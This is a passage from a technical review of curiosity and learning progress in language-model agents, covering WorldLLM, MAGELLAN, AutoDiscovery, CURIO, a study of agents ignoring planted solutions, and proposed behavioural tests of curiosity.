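The test was a text game in which the agent can water seeds to grow plants, feed a plant to a small herbivore, or feed two plants to a large one. Levy and colleagues compared three rewards. One was prediction error, in the form of surprisal. Another was the absolute learning progress on each transition,

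r = |log P(s′ | s, a, H_old) − log P(s′ | s, a, H_new)|,

where H_old and H_new are the hypotheses of successive rounds. The third averaged this progress over each of six types of transition that the researchers had defined by hand.

The table shows how much the hypotheses improved the predictions over 400 rounds, averaged over eight runs. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than without hypotheses, and 1 means they were perfect throughout.

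| How the Experimenter chose actions | Moving to an object | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| For prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| For learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| For learning progress by type | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| To match the test data | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

#### Why learning progress failed

A language model with fixed weights makes the same prediction whenever it reads the same hypotheses. The learning-progress reward was therefore exactly zero in every round where the system accepted no new proposals. It accepted about 20% of proposals at first and later only about 2%. If a round has five proposals and each has a 2% chance of being accepted, the hypotheses change in fewer than one round in ten.

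The early reward came from moving to objects, but the Statistician soon learned to predict these movements. The Experimenter then received almost no reward and went back to acting more or less at random. Most random actions are movements, so the Scientist kept receiving movements to explain and had little chance to discover how plants grow. Without new hypotheses, there was again no progress to reward.

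Averaging by type helped because each round kept 90% of the previous average, so the reward faded more slowly. Levy and colleagues describe this version as significantly better than random action, but the results varied widely. For growing a plant, it scored 0.42 ± 0.25, compared with 0.34 ± 0.24 for random action.

Prediction error also had an advantage specific to this game. The most complex events had the longest descriptions, and longer descriptions are usually less probable, so the reward led the Experimenter to the events from which the Scientist could learn most. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in more complex environments.

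The game was also deterministic, so the experiment didn't test Schmidhuber's 1991 objection about noise. It does show that a measure of progress is useless when the world model changes too rarely.

Many of the hypotheses were examples of past transitions rather than general rules. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, the Statistician predicted complex events no better with the hypotheses than without them.

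### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

Learning progress did better in another project from Oudeyer's group. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used it to choose which goals an agent should practise, as the group had done in earlier work on competence progress. Their game resembles WorldLLM's but adds carnivores, and each goal combines an instruction with the objects in the room. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a room with no water for the plants its prey eat. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

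A record of past attempts is of little use with so many goals, because 500,000 episodes allow an average of only 20 attempts at each. MAGELLAN instead trains a separately adapted copy of the agent's language model to predict C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve goal g. It also keeps earlier versions of this predictor. The estimated progress is

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

and the agent chooses goals in proportion to it, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training. The absolute value means that the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at.

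The predictor reads goals as text, so it can apply what it learns about one goal to similar ones. If the agent starts to succeed at growing carrots, the estimate for potatoes can rise before the agent has tried growing them. On goals the agent had never practised, the predictor's average error was 0.11. Keeping a separate record for each goal gave an error of 0.53, because every new goal had an estimate of zero.

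MAGELLAN was the only method tested that reached a 90% success rate on all four kinds of possible goal, from grasping objects to growing carnivores, without help from experts. One method that had such help learned faster. It measured progress on five groups of goals that the researchers had drawn up, with all the impossible goals in one group. When it explored at random, it picked a group first and so wasted a fifth of its random choices on impossible goals, compared with about four fifths for MAGELLAN, which picked among all goals.

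MAGELLAN's predictor trains on the result of every attempt, so its estimates can change gradually, whereas WorldLLM's predictions changed only when the system accepted a new hypothesis. This may be why learning progress worked in MAGELLAN but not in WorldLLM. However, Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN against other ways of measuring progress and against choosing goals evenly, but not against other kinds of curiosity. They also used a small model in a deterministic game and advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

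### Searching for surprising results

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies Bayesian surprise, previously used in games, to scientific data. The system receives a collection of datasets and a programming environment, but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis and samples the language model's answers to estimate its degree of belief in the hypothesis. Then it analyses the data and measures the belief again. The distance between the two beliefs is the reward for a tree search, which divides its effort between promising lines of inquiry and neglected ones.

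In a simplified version, belief could be the share of samples in which the model accepts the hypothesis. If the share goes from 30% to 90%, the KL divergence of the new belief from the old is 1.15 bits. If it goes from 90% to 95%, the divergence is 0.02 bits, so there is little reason for the search to keep confirming what the model already believed.

In a study, human participants were also surprised by two thirds of the discoveries that surprised the system. But a surprising result may be false. If the system tests 100 false hypotheses, and each has a 5% chance of looking true by accident, about five will look true, and these will probably be among its most surprising results. Unlike an ideal Bayesian observer, a language model may not account for such accidents.

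### The five commitments

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet certain conditions. They argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically, by drawing different samples from a model that doesn't change. Raising the randomness of the output, generating many answers and picking the best, or searching a tree of possible answers all vary what the agent produces without improving its knowledge of the environment. A curious agent has to make four commitments:

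1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, not what it will write itself.
2. Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes there.
3. It chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

A fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, where the agent also decides for itself what is worth predicting.

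Their example is an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic explorer generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious explorer keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

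| System | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | Rewards answers the model was unlikely to give | Predicts its own output, not the environment |
| Reflexion and Voyager | Store reflections on failures, or working code | Remember, but don't score predictions about the environment |
| The AI Scientist, AlphaEvolve and FunSearch | Search for ideas, programs or algorithms | Work inside a problem that people defined |
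| WorldLLM | Revises written hypotheses | Meets the first four commitments |
| SENSEI | Trains a world model and seeks epistemic uncertainty | Chooses actions by what it expects to learn, but its idea of what is interesting is fixed beforehand |
| AutoDiscovery | Seeks shifts in belief | Comes closest to the fifth commitment, but people supply the datasets |

The distinction between predicting the world and varying one's own output usefully separates CDE from WorldLLM. The fourth commitment, keeping the improvement, has weaker historical support. Amayuelas and colleagues don't include it in their list of recurring ingredients in earlier work on curiosity. Earlier designers had less reason to discuss it, because a network that learns by changing its weights keeps what it has learned unless later training overwrites it.

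An agent could also meet all four commitments by design and still have the noisy-television problem, spending its time watching static, because Amayuelas and colleagues allow it to measure expected improvement by prediction error. They accept WorldLLM even though its best version did this.

### Does learning from the context count?

The strongest objection to this position is that language models do learn from what they read. As an agent's context fills with observations, its predictions can become more accurate, and some researchers interpret this in-context learning as an implicit form of Bayesian inference. The model's weights stay fixed, but that doesn't rule out learning. A program that estimates a coin's chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) learns about the coin by updating its counts, even though its formula never changes.

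Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments, but say it doesn't meet the other two on its own, because the agent doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions and loses any improvement when the observations drop out of the context. They add that different prompts can't fix either problem. This is less certain for the choice of actions, since a user can ask an agent to run the most informative experiment, though whether the agent then does so would have to be tested.

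Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, examined whether a frozen in-context learner could supply the reward for curiosity. This would make learning progress much cheaper to calculate, because nobody would have to retrain a world model after every observation. One of their rewards measures how much an observation helps the learner predict everything that follows:

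r = Σ [log ρ(later observation | full history) − log ρ(later observation | history with this observation hidden)],

where ρ is the learner's probability and the sum covers the rest of the episode.

They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. Suppose an agent knows that a button turns a lamp on or off at random and that the lamp then stays as it is. The agent presses the button and waits one step. Seeing the lamp after the press lets it predict the lamp after the wait, which earns 1 bit, but it has learned nothing about how the lamp works. It could collect 1 bit every two steps forever by alternating presses and waits.

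This problem disappears when each result depends only on the action and on an unknown that stays the same, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward then never exceeds the information gain on average, and comes closer to it as the series gets longer. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this in three such settings:

- An agent measured an unknown function at points of its choice, and the measurements were much noisier in some places than in others.
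- In Mastermind, an agent guessed a secret code of colours. In the noisy version, one colour led to misleading feedback.
- In Alchemy, an agent combined stones and potions to find out the rules for changing the stones. In the noisy version, one kind of stone gave random results.

The same agents faced the same task with and without noise, a comparison that earlier studies often left out. Without noise, agents rewarded for surprisal did well in Mastermind and Alchemy. With noise, they did worse in all three settings than agents that acted at random, while the new reward and a form of Schmidhuber's learning progress remained effective.

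The theorem by Elmoznino and colleagues shows that the reward will sometimes be wrong in environments that actions can change. It doesn't show that an agent following the reward must explore badly there, and they ran no experiments in such environments. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite this work as showing that in-context curiosity works only when actions don't change the environment. Elmoznino and colleagues' agents choose actions in order to learn, which is the third commitment, but the policy had to be trained beforehand on many similar environments, and the agents keep nothing after the context ends.

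### Agents that use tools

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that interacting with an environment is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient. They are responding to another objection, that modern agents already interact with an environment. A coding agent, for example, runs a command, reads the error message and changes its plan, which looks much like a scientist doing experiments. Their evidence comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026).

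Engländer and colleagues put complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. In two sets of programming tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails, the help text described a command that returned the full solution. The researchers recorded how often an agent saw the file or command, and how often it opened the file or tried the command.

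| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The agents could use the solution when they paid attention to it, since they solved far more tasks when the researchers put it directly into the user's request. They also didn't seem to suspect a trap. When an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the solution, according to another language model that classified the runs.

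More reasoning helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or used the solution in 11% of runs with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. Telling agents to investigate every file they found also helped. But even with the best settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs. Engländer and colleagues tested only three families of models, none among the strongest available by late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

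In the paper's experiments, giving agents a special tool for editing files raised their success on the original tasks but made them less likely to open a solution they had seen. This contradicts the paper's claim that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at the original tasks. An agent that knows a reliable procedure can do well by following it, and exploring takes time.

These results are good evidence that agents often fail to follow up a surprise, which is a failure to choose actions in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues use them to argue that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions, but Engländer and colleagues didn't measure predictions. An agent could learn a great deal about a codebase from its commands and still not open an unexpected file.

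### Training that changes the weights

Amayuelas and colleagues reject the objection that the learning they look for takes place during reinforcement learning. Such training does change a language model's weights and adapt the model to its environment over many episodes. They argue that this comes too late, because earlier training may have given the agent a better policy, but the agent can't use that training to revise a prediction after a surprising result and then act on the revision.

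Training can also narrow exploration. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix of tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the hidden solutions. The specialised copy succeeded more often in a single attempt (44.2% versus 34.5%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved more tasks (69.0% versus 65.8%), which suggests it tried more varied approaches. Both copies learned from examples of successful runs, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

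The distinction between training and use is becoming less clear because some methods update weights during an episode, as Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge. *CURIO* (2026) describes a system that continues to train a language model while it works on a problem. A small network predicts how the model's internal representation will change from one token to the next, and its predictions provide a curiosity bonus. On six tasks, including mathematics problems and denoising single-cell data, the results depended on how heavily this bonus was weighted. *CURIO* avoids the objection about timing because it trains the model during use, but its network predicts the model's own text, so it would probably fail to meet the first commitment for the same reason as CDE.

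### Telling curiosity from success

For systems whose parts are open to inspection, Amayuelas and colleagues check the commitments against the design. For others, they propose behavioural tests of the first four commitments:

| Commitment | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the researcher scores the prediction. |
| Improve from interaction | After some observations, its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't make the observations. |
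| Act to learn | Between actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the researcher removes its curiosity signal. |
| Keep the improvement | Its predictions stay accurate when the researcher clears its context, but not when the researcher also clears its stored memory. |

The test of acting to learn is stricter than the corresponding commitment. Whether an agent passes can depend on how much noise the test includes. An agent rewarded for prediction error would pass in an environment with little noise, like WorldLLM's game, but fail in a room with a noisy television.

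Only the first two of these tests work entirely without looking inside the agent, although Amayuelas and colleagues say that they all do. To remove a curiosity signal or clear a stored memory, a researcher has to know where it is. In a large language model, a preference for informative actions might not come from a separate signal.

Most benchmarks for research agents score only the final result. A high score in an unfamiliar environment shows that an agent explored well enough to succeed, but not what guided its exploration. The agent might have chosen informative experiments, relied on prior knowledge, or made many attempts. To distinguish these possibilities, a benchmark would have to record the agent's predictions as it explores and compare them with those of an agent that hadn't seen the same observations.
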